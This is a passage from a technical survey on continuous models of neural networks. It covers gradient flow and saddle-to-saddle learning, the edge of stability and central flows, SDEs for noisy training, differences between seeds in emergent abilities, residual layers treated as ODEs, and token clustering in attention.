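∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

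over one full turn. This is again the score that peaks at the right answer. The real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under a curve by a row of rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its activation and phase set the height, and the size of its output weight sets the width.

Elementary calculus gives a bound on the error of this approximation. If the slope of the curve never exceeds K, a rectangle of width d whose height matches the curve at its midpoint is off by at most Kd²/4. Here K is 2. With 100 evenly spaced phases, the errors add up to at most about 0.2, compared with a peak of 0.67. The true error would be below 0.001, because the errors of neighbouring rectangles mostly cancel, but the cruder bound holds for every pair of inputs without testing any of them. Computing it takes a single pass through the neurons, whereas running the network on all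 pairs takes p² passes.

In a trained network, the phases are unevenly spaced, which widens some rectangles, and the waves are imperfect, which requires additional error terms. All of these quantities come from the weights of the particular network being examined. The integral therefore serves the same purpose as the human-written description in the compact proofs for "output the largest number". It gives what the layer should compute, and the bound limits how far this particular layer can deviate from it.

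## Do differential equations predict sudden changes in training?

Under gradient flow, the weights change smoothly, but the loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop. In the simplest case, one can calculate before training starts when the drop will come. However, gradient flow assumes infinitely small steps, and the steps in practical training are often large enough to change where the weights end up.

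### A jump with a date

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved gradient flow for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. Such a network learns a linear map, which they split into independent patterns, each with a strength s computed from the training data. If the data describe living things, the strongest pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

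For each pattern, the network multiplies an input weight v by an output weight u, and the loss is ½(s − uv)². Gradient flow then gives

du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

If u and v start out equal, their product a = uv, which is how much of the pattern the network has learned, obeys

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to a. It speeds up as a grows, and slows down again as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, the network has learned half the pattern at time

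t = (1/2s) · log((s − a₀)/a₀)

With a₀ = 0.000001, this is about 6.9 for s = 1 and 13.1 for s = 0.5. A network that learns both patterns develops like this:

| Time | Strong pattern (s = 1) | Weak pattern (s = 0.5) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.21 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
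| 13 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

With a step size of 0.001, the two half-way points come at about steps 6,900 and 13,100. The formula uses only the data and the size of the starting weights, so it predicts when a change will happen from quantities known in advance.

Saxe and colleagues derived the formula for uncorrelated inputs and for starting weights that keep the patterns separate. With small random weights, the patterns compete and learning comes later than predicted, but the simulated curves stayed close to the formula. The curves for a network with tanh neurons trained on the same data also stayed close, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. A linear network can't learn XOR, so the result doesn't apply directly to discrete tasks.

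### From one saddle to the next

At time 9 in the table, the network has learned the strong pattern but has barely begun to learn the weak one. Its weights are near a saddle, a point from which the loss can still fall in a few directions. The point where all weights are zero is also a saddle. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, every resting point other than the best solutions is a saddle, so training can slow down near one but doesn't get stuck.

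Smaller starting weights make the jumps look more abrupt. With a₀ = 10⁻¹², the half-way points move to 13.8 and 26.9, but each rise takes as long as before. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves more generally that training stays near each saddle for a time that grows like the logarithm of 1 divided by the initial size, then moves to the next saddle in a time that doesn't depend on the initial size. In the lazy regime, however, every component of the error starts to decay at once.

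Networks learn Fourier waves for modular addition in the order described in the previous section, with the same pattern of waits and drops. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved that training moves from saddle to saddle in linear networks, and in two-layer nonlinear networks for particular training data. Nobody has proved this for all of training in deeper nonlinear networks.

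### Hidden progress on parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of two to four bits in inputs of up to 30 bits. All 15 learned the task within 100,000 steps in a fair share of runs. In almost all of them, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

Experiments suggest that training does not find the right bits by random search, though such a curve might give that impression. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. A wider network would also give a random search more chances to succeed, but beyond a certain width the learning time stopped improving. Learning time depended mainly on the random starting weights, and much less on which examples the network then saw.

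Barak and colleagues attribute the success to the gradient, which is larger for the weights on the relevant bits. In one example, a single ReLU neuron has 51 input bits, all with weight 1, and the correct answer is the XOR of two of them. Averaged over all possible inputs, the gradient has a size of about 0.056 for each of the two relevant weights and 0.001 for each of the others, so the first step moves the relevant weights about 50 times as far. With four relevant bits, the sizes are 0.0011 and 0.00007. The gradient is still larger for the relevant weights, but detecting the difference takes many more examples.

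While the loss was flat, the largest change in any weight since the start of training kept growing. This measure behaved differently on random labels. Tracking it could have revealed the network's progress thousands of steps before that progress was visible in the error.

Gradient flow reproduces the jump in an idealised network. The network divides the bits into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, and multiplies together k weighted sums, one per block. With four blocks of 100 bits and all weights starting at 1, only the weights on the relevant bits change, and each obeys

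dw/dt = w³

The solution is w = 1/√(1 − 2t). At t = 0.48, w is only 5, and until then the network gets more than 49 per cent of inputs wrong. Just before t = 0.5, w passes 99, so each relevant bit outweighs the other 99 in its block combined and every answer is right. The network spends 96 per cent of its training time with accuracy close to chance. Barak and colleagues proved that, for any k of at least 3, this share approaches 100 per cent as the blocks grow.

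Two of the wider networks with polynomial activation functions improved steadily from the start, so the task alone doesn't cause the plateau. The progress measure came from a theory of this particular task. Tracking the merging of states that turns a network into a parity machine, as described by Van Rossem and Saxe, would require a different measure.

### Jumps that come from the score

Some apparent jumps only reflect how researchers score the answers, while the model itself improves gradually. Suppose a model adds 40-digit numbers, gets each digit right with probability p, and scores a point only if all 40 are right. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99, the score rises from 1 to 13 to 67 per cent.

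Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this explains most of the sudden new abilities reported in large language models, and called them a mirage. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reply in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that some jumps are real. They note that by Schaeffer's own count, about 8 per cent of the tasks with the most abrupt improvements in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still showed abrupt improvements under smoother scores.

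The jumps in linear networks appear in the squared error itself, so they aren't caused by the choice of score. The same is true of parity, where the loss stays flat along with the accuracy. Even there, the weights change more smoothly, so whether a change counts as sudden depends on what one measures. For a safety test, the relevant measure is usually what the model can do.

### When steps are not small

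Suppose a network has one weight x and the loss 5x², which has a curvature of 10 everywhere. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.05, x halves at every step and converges to 0. With η = 0.25, x goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and diverges. Gradient flow starting at x = 1 gives x = e^(−10t) in both cases, which converges to 0.

Gradient descent on such a bowl diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 40 for the smaller step and 8 for the larger. In a network with many weights, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction is called the sharpness. If the network's loss were also such a bowl, training would work only if the sharpness stayed below 2/η.

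*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that the sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches 2/η. Theorists still can't explain this rise. The weights then start to bounce from side to side, but training neither diverges nor stalls. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovers around 2/η, and the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run.

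The step size can determine which solution training finds. *Rod Flow* (2026) gives an example with two weights and the loss √(1 + x²y²). Every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and its sharpness is x². From x = 3 and y = 0.1, gradient flow goes almost straight to the nearest minimum, where the sharpness is 9. Gradient descent with step size η = 0.5 can't converge there because the sharpness limit for that step size is 4. Instead, y jumps from 0.1 to −0.33 to 0.72, while x falls with each step. Gradient descent eventually converges at about x = 1.85, where the sharpness is 3.4.

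### A differential equation for the average path

Bouncing lowers the sharpness because of a term that analyses of gradient descent usually leave out. If the weights are a distance x from a central point w, along the sharpest direction u, the gradient there is approximately

∇L(w) + x S u + ½x² ∇S

where S is the sharpness at w. The middle term changes sign with each bounce and cancels over two steps. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides and pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Alex Damian and colleagues identified this effect in 2023.

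Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the bounces to get a new differential equation, the central flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ² ∇S(w)

Here σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, σ² takes the value that stops it from rising further:

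σ² = 2 (−∇L·∇S) / |∇S|²

For example, if gradient flow would raise the sharpness at a rate of 3 and |∇S|² is 4, then σ² must be 1.5 so that the penalty lowers the sharpness at the same rate, ½ × 1.5 × 4 = 3. When several directions reach the limit at once, a matrix replaces σ².

Researchers can check the predicted σ² against the bounces of a real network. Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow side by side on six architectures, including a transformer and a Mamba network. Three learned to classify photographs and three to sort sequences, a discrete task. In one image model with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900. From then on, gradient descent moved steadily away from the path of gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the bounces and the average loss.

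The match gets worse with larger steps, large spikes in the loss, and activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU. It is also often worse with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error. The derivation is informal, and the networks were small and trained on the whole training set at every step. Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box, so the equation doesn't describe which mechanism a network learns.

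The central flow's own loss never rises, so it can't predict individual spikes. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, keeps more detail by using three equations, one each for the centre of the bounces, their direction and their size x. The last of these is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

With a step size of 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, the bounces grow by about 10 per cent each step. They start from a tiny disturbance, such as a rounding error, so they take a while to become large enough to lower the sharpness. Meanwhile, the sharpness overshoots its limit and the loss spikes. Marion's equations reproduced these early spikes in an image model. The timing of the spikes depends on the size of the initial disturbance, which the modeller has to choose.

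Marion also objected that the original version of rod flow, a model that follows pairs of consecutive steps, misses this early phase. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, traced the problem to an error and corrected it. They showed that the corrected rod flow averages only over the flips from side to side, while the central flow also averages over the slower cycles in which the bounces grow and shrink. They extended both flows to optimizers with momentum, including Adam and its common variant AdamW.

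The central flow is the gradient flow with a curvature penalty used earlier to defend the Discretization Hypothesis. But it depends on the step size η, so it is not the limit as the step size goes to zero.

### Equations for noisy training

The small batches of stochastic gradient descent make training noisy. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes this by adding a random term to gradient flow:

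dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(ηΣ(X)) dW

Here Σ measures how much the gradient varies from batch to batch, and W is a continuous random walk. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) derives the equation by matching the average and the variance of each training step, assuming small steps.

The noise matters in practice. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021), an image classifier reached 75.5 per cent accuracy on new images when it trained on the whole dataset at every step, and 89.4 per cent when it trained on small batches. Replacing the batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same variance gave 89.3 per cent, so the exact shape of the noise, which the SDE ignores, made almost no difference.

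Li and colleagues devised a way to test the SDE at realistic step sizes by moving gradually from ordinary training towards it. They replace each step with l smaller ones and make the gradient noisier to compensate. For l = 5, they take twice the gradient of one batch minus the gradient of another. The average gradient stays the same, and the variance is 2² + 1² = 5 times as large. As l grows, training approaches the SDE. If the results don't change along the way, the SDE describes ordinary training well.

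For one image network, the results hardly changed with batches of 128 and a step size of 0.8. They did change with batches of 1,024 and a step size of 6.4, so the SDE failed there. This failure matters in practice because engineers speed up training on many processors with a rule that fits the SDE, in which multiplying both the batch size and the step size by eight leaves the noise term unchanged.

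Li and colleagues also showed that, for networks that rescale their internal signals, as most modern ones do, the SDE can hold only if the noise in the gradient is larger than the gradient itself late in training. One ordinary run is enough to estimate an upper limit on how much the batch can grow before the rule fails. For example, if the variance of the noise is three times the squared gradient, the rule fails once the batch grows more than eightfold, if not sooner.

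Cohen and colleagues give a related reason why the SDE can't always be right. As the batch grows to include the whole dataset, the noise disappears and the SDE turns into gradient flow, which doesn't match gradient descent at the edge of stability. A central flow for noisy training doesn't exist yet.

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived stochastic differential equations (SDEs) for Adam and a similar optimizer and supported them with proofs and experiments. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) acknowledges that such approximations can fail when steps are large, and says they are useful mainly as simplifications that help intuition. Even an accurate SDE predicts a distribution of outcomes, not when a jump will happen in a particular run.

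### Same training, different outcomes

Zhao and colleagues measured such a distribution directly. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.

At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful ones rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Suppose that successful networks score 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent. If the share of successes rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the average rises from 39 to 56 per cent, but the most common result changes from failure to success. A developer who trains one network at each size could see a sudden jump, steady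 improvement or even a setback, depending on luck.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the largest loss on any token of the answer. Success did appear abruptly as network size increased. No network with fewer than three layers or only one attention head per layer succeeded, but some networks just above these limits did. Most runs at that size still failed, so testing each size with a single run would probably have overestimated the minimum.

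An average score can hide the groups. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and an incorrect one. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules, because they applied neither consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0. If 70 per cent of the six-layer networks had learned the right rule and the rest the wrong one, their average would also have been 70 per cent.

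Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training with 80 different seeds. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the training data, most copies of the model with half a billion weights scored near zero because they failed to answer in the right format. With 10 per cent, some copies still failed and the others scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. With more than 20 per cent, all of them scored around that level or above. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10 per cent.

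The ordinary training loss varied only slightly from seed to seed, around a single value, and showed no such groups. A scaling law could therefore predict the loss accurately without predicting whether a given model has an ability.

These results strengthen the case for examining each trained network individually, because they show a property that varies between training runs. But they come from small models and partly reset ones. Large models trained from scratch may vary less, since larger models succeeded more reliably in most of the experiments.

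### Forecasts for large models

None of these equations has forecast a sudden change in a large language model before it happened. The formula for linear networks requires the strength of each pattern in the data. Nobody knows how to compute this strength from ordinary text for an ability such as arithmetic, or whether such a number exists. For parity, researchers knew which k bits were relevant, so they could work out what to measure.

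Following a central flow requires calculating gradients and curvatures of the real loss all along the path, which takes more computation than the training itself. Even Edge Flow, which takes less, needs about three times as much computation as gradient descent. These equations can explain a training run and show how a different step size would change it, but they don't predict sudden changes in advance.

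Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, alongside scaling laws. It is a good example of what such laws can do so far, since it predicts the value at which the sharpness will settle in many kinds of network but not when a network will learn to add.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast for a large model needs two numbers, the probability that training succeeds and the score of a successful run. Estimating the probability takes many runs, which developers can afford only for small models. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried a cheaper method. They trained existing models further on a task that only larger models could do, and in some cases smaller models learned it. This suggests that the smaller models had the capacity for the task but had seen too few examples of it. Developers could use the same method to look for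 dangerous abilities that a somewhat larger model might acquire without special training.

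## Can layers and tokens be treated as a continuum?

A continuous model of depth can fit real networks even if neighbouring layers have very different weights, because an average over many layers becomes smooth. A continuous model of tokens works less well. It captures attention's tendency to pull tokens together, which trained models largely counteract, and its simplest form ignores the order of the text.

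### Layers as steps in time

A residual layer adds an update to its input:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + f(hₖ, θₖ)

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the stack of layers with a differential equation,

dh/dt = f(h, t, θ)

in which t measures depth. A standard numerical solver computes the output and can take more steps for some inputs than for others. The simplest such solver, Euler's method, takes L equal steps and adds 1/L times f at each one. A residual network with L layers does the same if it multiplies its updates by 1/L. For the equation dh/dt = h, starting from 1, the exact answer at t = 1 is 2.718. Ten layers give 2.594 and a hundred give 2.705.

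This example works because every layer does the same thing. If the layers differ, the result depends on how their updates add up. Suppose that each of 10,000 layers adds either 1 or −1, multiplied by a fixed factor:

| Updates | Total with factor 1/L | Total with factor 1/√L |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 1 | 100 |
| In random directions | about 0.01 | about 1 |

*Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) proves the general version. Independent random weights with the factor 1/√L lead to a stochastic differential equation, so the signal follows a random path. Weights that vary smoothly from layer to layer, with the factor 1/L, lead to an ordinary differential equation, so the signal follows a smooth path. With independent random weights and the factor 1/L, the updates cancel, so a very deep untrained network passes its input on almost unchanged.

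The factor also determines how much each layer learns, by the same kind of scaling argument that separates the lazy and mean-field limits in width. Suppose training changes every layer's response by δ in a useful direction. With the factor 1/√L, the output changes by √L·δ. To keep this change near 1, δ must shrink like 1/√L, so each layer in a very deep network behaves like its linear approximation. With the factor 1/L, the output changes by δ, so each layer can change substantially at any depth.

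### Swapping 0 and 1

A single layer can easily perform some discrete operations that are impossible for a one-dimensional flow. The simplest is swapping 0 and 1, which the parity machine must do to its state whenever a 1 arrives. One residual layer with the update 1 − 2x performs the swap, because x + (1 − 2x) = 1 − x.

A flow can't do this because the path that starts at 1 and the path that starts at 0 would have to meet. The gap between them begins at 1 and would have to end at −1, so at some moment it would be zero. Since the equation determines everything that happens from there, the paths would then stay together for good. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, proved this for the points −1 and 1. When they trained a flow to swap them, it sent both to 0, the compromise with the smallest squared error.

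The same obstacle appears as a residual network gets deeper. If L layers each add (1 − 2x)/L, every layer multiplies the gap between two points by 1 − 2/L. One layer turns a gap of 1 into −1. Two layers reduce it to 0, so both points end at ½. Ten layers leave a gap of 0.11, which approaches 0.14 as L grows, and the points keep their original order. In general, a layer can reverse the order of two points only if its update decreases faster than x increases, and dividing the update by a large enough L prevents this.

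XOR has the same problem if a network begins by adding the two bits. The correct outputs for the sums 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 0. A one-dimensional flow keeps the sums in order, so no threshold at the end can separate 1 from both 0 and 2. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives an equivalent example with three points on a line.

An extra dimension removes the obstacle. Give each input x a second coordinate y that starts at 0, and let

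dx/dt = −πy and dy/dt = π(x − ½)

This equation rotates the plane around (½, 0). After half a turn, at t = 1, the two points have swapped places without meeting, because they stay on opposite sides of a circle. A 100-layer network that applies Euler's method to this equation sends 0 to about 1.03 and 1 to about −0.03, which round to the correct values.

Dupont and colleagues added dimensions by appending zeros to the input. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this raised a flow's accuracy from 53.7 to 60.6 per cent with the same number of weights. They also proved that a flow in any number of dimensions can only stretch and bend the space of inputs. For instance, it can't move a disc out of a ring that surrounds it in the plane. This restriction matters less for discrete tasks, because their inputs are separate points that can move around each other in two or more dimensions.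 *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) adds that if the equation changes with time, two paths may pass through the same place at different times.

A language model's residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so continuous depth does not stop it from computing discrete functions. However, a flow can't merge two different states. It can bring the XOR inputs 00 and 11 close together, but the output layer has to map both to the same answer.

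### Do trained networks follow a smooth path?

Even when each layer's update is small, a differential equation approximates a residual network well only if neighbouring layers have similar weights. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give an example in which the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each of the L layers adds its squared weight divided by L. The updates total 1 at any depth. But in a differential equation whose weight moves linearly between 1 and −1, the weight passes through 0 each time, and the total is only ⅓.

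Sander and colleagues proved that gradient descent preserves this similarity in networks with linear layers if neighbouring weights start close together and the initial loss is small. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) obtained a limit of this kind for nonlinear networks after training, also from a special starting point. Other evidence was less favourable. The paths were rough and crossed each other in one of Sander and colleagues' trained networks, which had 300 layers and a one-dimensional state. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) reports that the limit can be an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one or neither, depending on how trained weights scale with depth.

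Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, showed that neighbouring layers don't need to be alike. In this theory, each layer has M units, such as neurons or attention heads, and adds their responses multiplied by 1/(LM). All units start with independent random weights. Over a short stretch of depth the state hardly changes, so many layers in a row respond to nearly the same input. Their random differences average out, and the average moves the state along a smooth path. After a fixed number of training steps, the network's output differs from the limit by at most about

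1/L + 1/√(LM)

up to constants. The first term is the usual error of Euler's method, and the second comes from averaging over finitely many units. Even with one unit per layer, the error vanishes as the network gets deeper. Experiments with small networks confirmed both rates.

The constants depend on D, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. When each layer contains a small two-layer network, the second term becomes √(D/(LM)). M is usually similar to D, so this is about 1/√L, or 0.1 for 100 layers. The gap between a real model and its limit could therefore be much larger than the 1/L error of Euler's method.

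The factor 1/L has proved useful in practice. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths with 1/L, but not with 1/√L or with ordinary μP, which adjusts only for width. At 1.9 billion weights, models with the factor 1/L needed 11.8 per cent less computation than models trained with μP when both had their best shape, and 34.4 per cent less when both had 179 layers. The continuous limit is therefore a good guide to setting up training, but these results don't show what path the states take.

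Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured token states in Pythia, a family of open language models. The angle by which a middle layer turns a token's state shrank roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, as a smooth path requires. But the updates of neighbouring layers were almost unrelated, whereas on a smooth path they would point in nearly the same direction.

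The loss also fell more slowly with depth than it would if the layers followed a smooth path. In a fit to about 200 language models, the depth-dependent part of the loss fell as L^(−1.2 ± 0.3), where L is the number of layers. Liu and colleagues compare this with two calculations. If each layer is one step along a smooth path, its error is about 1/L². L independent errors of this size add up to about 1/L^1.5, and since the loss grows with the square of the total error, it falls as 1/L³. If each layer instead makes its own noisy estimate of the whole transformation, each error is about 1/L, the total error is about 1/√L, and the loss falls as 1/L. They conclude that most layers work as an ensemble whose errors partly cancel, though they can't exclude other explanations. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this account does not explain why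 the layers behave alike.

These measurements are evidence against the kind of smoothness that Sander and colleagues studied, but not necessarily against the kind in Chizat's theory. A single layer's update can also be mostly noise in Chizat's theory, so neighbouring updates can look unrelated even though their sum follows a smooth path. If the averaging error is about 1/√L, its square is about 1/L, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found.

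In either case, no single middle layer does much of the computation. Liu and colleagues still found that different groups of layers had different functions. When a Pythia model completed a sentence about the Space Needle's location, an earlier group retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later one extracted "Seattle". The first and last layers also differed from the rest, turning the states by almost a right angle however many layers the network had. A continuous model of depth therefore suits the layers within a group better than it suits the whole network.

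### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Attention pulls each token's state towards a weighted average of the others, so Borjan Geshkovski, Cyril Letrouit, Yury Polyanskiy and Philippe Rigollet treat tokens as particles that attract one another. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) proved the first clustering results, and *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) extended them to particles on a sphere.

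Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys the results so far. Each of the T tokens is a vector xᵢ of length 1 in d dimensions, and it moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ [ Σⱼ e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ / Σⱼ e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) ]

Time t again stands for depth. The fraction is the attention average, and β sets how sharply the weights in it increase with the similarity between tokens. The projection Pᵢ removes the part of this average that would move the token off the sphere. It stands in for layer normalisation, which real transformers use to control the size of their states. When T is large, a density can replace the list of tokens. This density obeys the same kind of equation as the density of neurons in the mean-field limit, with depth in place of training time.

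The main theorem is that, from almost every starting arrangement, all the tokens converge to a single point as t goes to infinity. It holds for two or more tokens, three or more dimensions and any β ≥ 0. The proof uses an energy that grows as tokens come together, and attention always moves the tokens so as to increase it. Tokens can also rest in other arrangements, such as two tokens at opposite poles, but these are saddles, so almost no starting arrangement leads to them.

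The theorem applies to a much simplified transformer, with one attention head per layer, no feed-forward layers (the small networks that process each token separately) and every weight matrix equal to the identity at every depth. Every token also attends to every other, whereas in most language models a token attends only to itself and earlier ones. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) removes this last difference and still finds convergence to a point.

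### Clusters that last

The theorem also assumes infinite depth, and convergence can be extremely slow. Take two equal clusters at right angles to each other. At the start, a token gives the other cluster a share 1/(e^β + 1) of its attention, which falls quickly as β grows. Solving the equation for this case gives

| β | Attention to the other cluster | Time until the clusters are 26° apart |
|---|---|---|
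| 1 | 27% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 17 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,130 |

If one layer corresponds to one unit of time, a 100-layer model with β = 10 would end with two separate clusters, and the tokens within each cluster would have become practically identical long before the last layer.

In the general pattern Rigollet describes, well-separated groups of tokens contract within a time proportional to β, then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β. They then merge in pairs, the closest first. For large β, the energy stays flat for long stretches and jumps at each merger, much as the loss does when training moves from saddle to saddle. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, explain how the groups form. If the tokens start almost evenly spread, small ripples in their density grow, and β determines which ripple grows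 fastest and so how many clusters appear.

For a discrete task, the intermediate clusters are more useful than the final one because they can sort tokens into categories. Once all the tokens are at a single point, they can't be told apart.

The theory also helps explain why many language models, including GPT and Llama, normalise a token's state before attention instead of after it. When normalisation comes first, the states get longer with depth, so each update turns them less. For equally spaced tokens, let ρ be the cosine of the angle between any two. Then 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t) if normalisation comes after attention, but only like 1/t² if it comes before. At t = 20, ignoring constants, these values are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 0.0025. The first is so small that rounding errors would hide any difference between the tokens.

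Long texts need a larger β. Suppose the cosine between any two tokens is ½. A token then gives itself a weight of e^β and the others a combined weight of about T·e^(β/2). The two are equal when β = 2 log T, about 14 for 1,000 tokens and 28 for a million. If β stays well below this value as T grows, a single attention layer turns all tokens in almost the same direction, and if β is well above it, tokens attend almost only to themselves. Rigollet notes that several systems for long texts, including Qwen, scale attention with log T for this reason.

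### What training changes

Some trained models do show clustering. Rigollet reproduces measurements of ALBERT, a language model from 2019, in which the cosines between tokens move towards 1 over 48 layers. ALBERT is an unusually favourable case because it uses the same weights in every layer, as the theorem assumes.

Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, added feed-forward layers whose weights are trained separately at each depth. Attention stays fixed, and training minimises the loss plus a penalty on large weights. In a very deep network, counteracting attention in every layer would add up to a large penalty. The loss and penalty together are lowest when the tokens cluster early, stay clustered through the middle layers and are moved by the last few layers to where the loss is low. Isobe and colleagues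 proved that clustering persists through the middle layers when the weights are optimal, and showed that a single step of gradient descent can make the tokens leave the cluster near the final layer.

Measurements of current models don't show such a collapse in the middle. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) studied eight trained models with 28 to 48 layers, using 96 long documents. At each layer, they measured how much the tokens within a document vary and how far the document's average is from that of the other documents. In the later layers, the tokens varied along about 117 directions. Based on their typical figures, the variance within a document was about ten times the squared distance between its average and the others'. This variance would have been close to zero if each document's tokens had collapsed to their own point.

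Song and colleagues also did 156 runs with random weights instead of trained ones. Most of these networks drifted towards collapse if the random weights were small, and towards noise if they were large. The trained models entered a region between the two after about a tenth of their layers and stayed there. The clustering theory therefore seems to describe some untrained networks better than trained ones.

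This result conflicts less with the ALBERT result than it seems to. A component that all tokens share pushes every cosine towards 1, but Song and colleagues' measures subtract it. They also left out the last layer, the first few tokens of each document and tokens with unusually large states, so their study can't show what happens in those cases. Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers hardly changed about 0.4 per cent of tokens, which a description of typical tokens would miss. The ones they checked were the first tokens in their documents.

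### What a population of tokens leaves out

A density records how many tokens are in each state, but not their order. For the flip-flop, the sequences "write 0, write 1, read" and "write 1, write 0, read" contain the same tokens, but the correct answers are 1 and 0 respectively. If a token's state contains no information about its position, both sequences have the same density, so no equation for the density can distinguish them.

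Isobe and colleagues suggest attaching a position or label to each particle when the task is to predict the next token. Real transformers also give their tokens information about position. The two sequences then have different densities, but the difference shrinks to zero as the text gets longer. In a text of 10,000 tokens, swapping two write commands changes only 0.02 per cent of the density. The answer can then be recovered only if attention becomes sharp enough to pick out a single token, a problem discussed in the next section.

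The loss of identity also shows up in measurements. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) followed about 25,000 vocabulary items through Pythia-160M. Each item's path was the model's average state just before that item appeared in the text. Quemy then fitted an equation in which the next step depends only on the path's current position and on fresh random noise at every layer.

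In the middle of the network, the simulated paths had only about half the spread of the real ones. When each simulated path used one real item's deviations from the equation instead of new random noise, the spread was between 93 and 119 per cent of the real spread until the final step. Much of the apparent noise was therefore a lasting property of the individual item. Only 48 per cent of the real paths moved towards crowded regions, about as many as expected by chance. This doesn't directly refute the clustering theory, because Quemy averaged over many texts and the theory is about the tokens within a single text.

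## Can continuous networks compute discrete functions exactly?

A continuous function that gives 0 for one input and 1 for another must take every value in between somewhere on the line joining the two inputs. This causes no errors when inputs have a fixed length, because the points in between never occur as inputs. The two-neuron formula for XOR from the first section, for example, is continuous but exactly right on all four inputs. Language models also compute outputs for points between tokens, and *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) found that they treat such points as meaningful, but no text contains them.

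Exact computation becomes harder when one set of weights has to handle inputs of any length. In a transformer's attention layers, a token's share of the average tends to shrink as the input grows, so changing one token tends to affect the result less, whereas flipping one bit changes the parity of a string of any length.

### The influence of one token

An attention layer gives every token j a score aⱼ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

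weight of token j = e^(aⱼ) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(aₙ))

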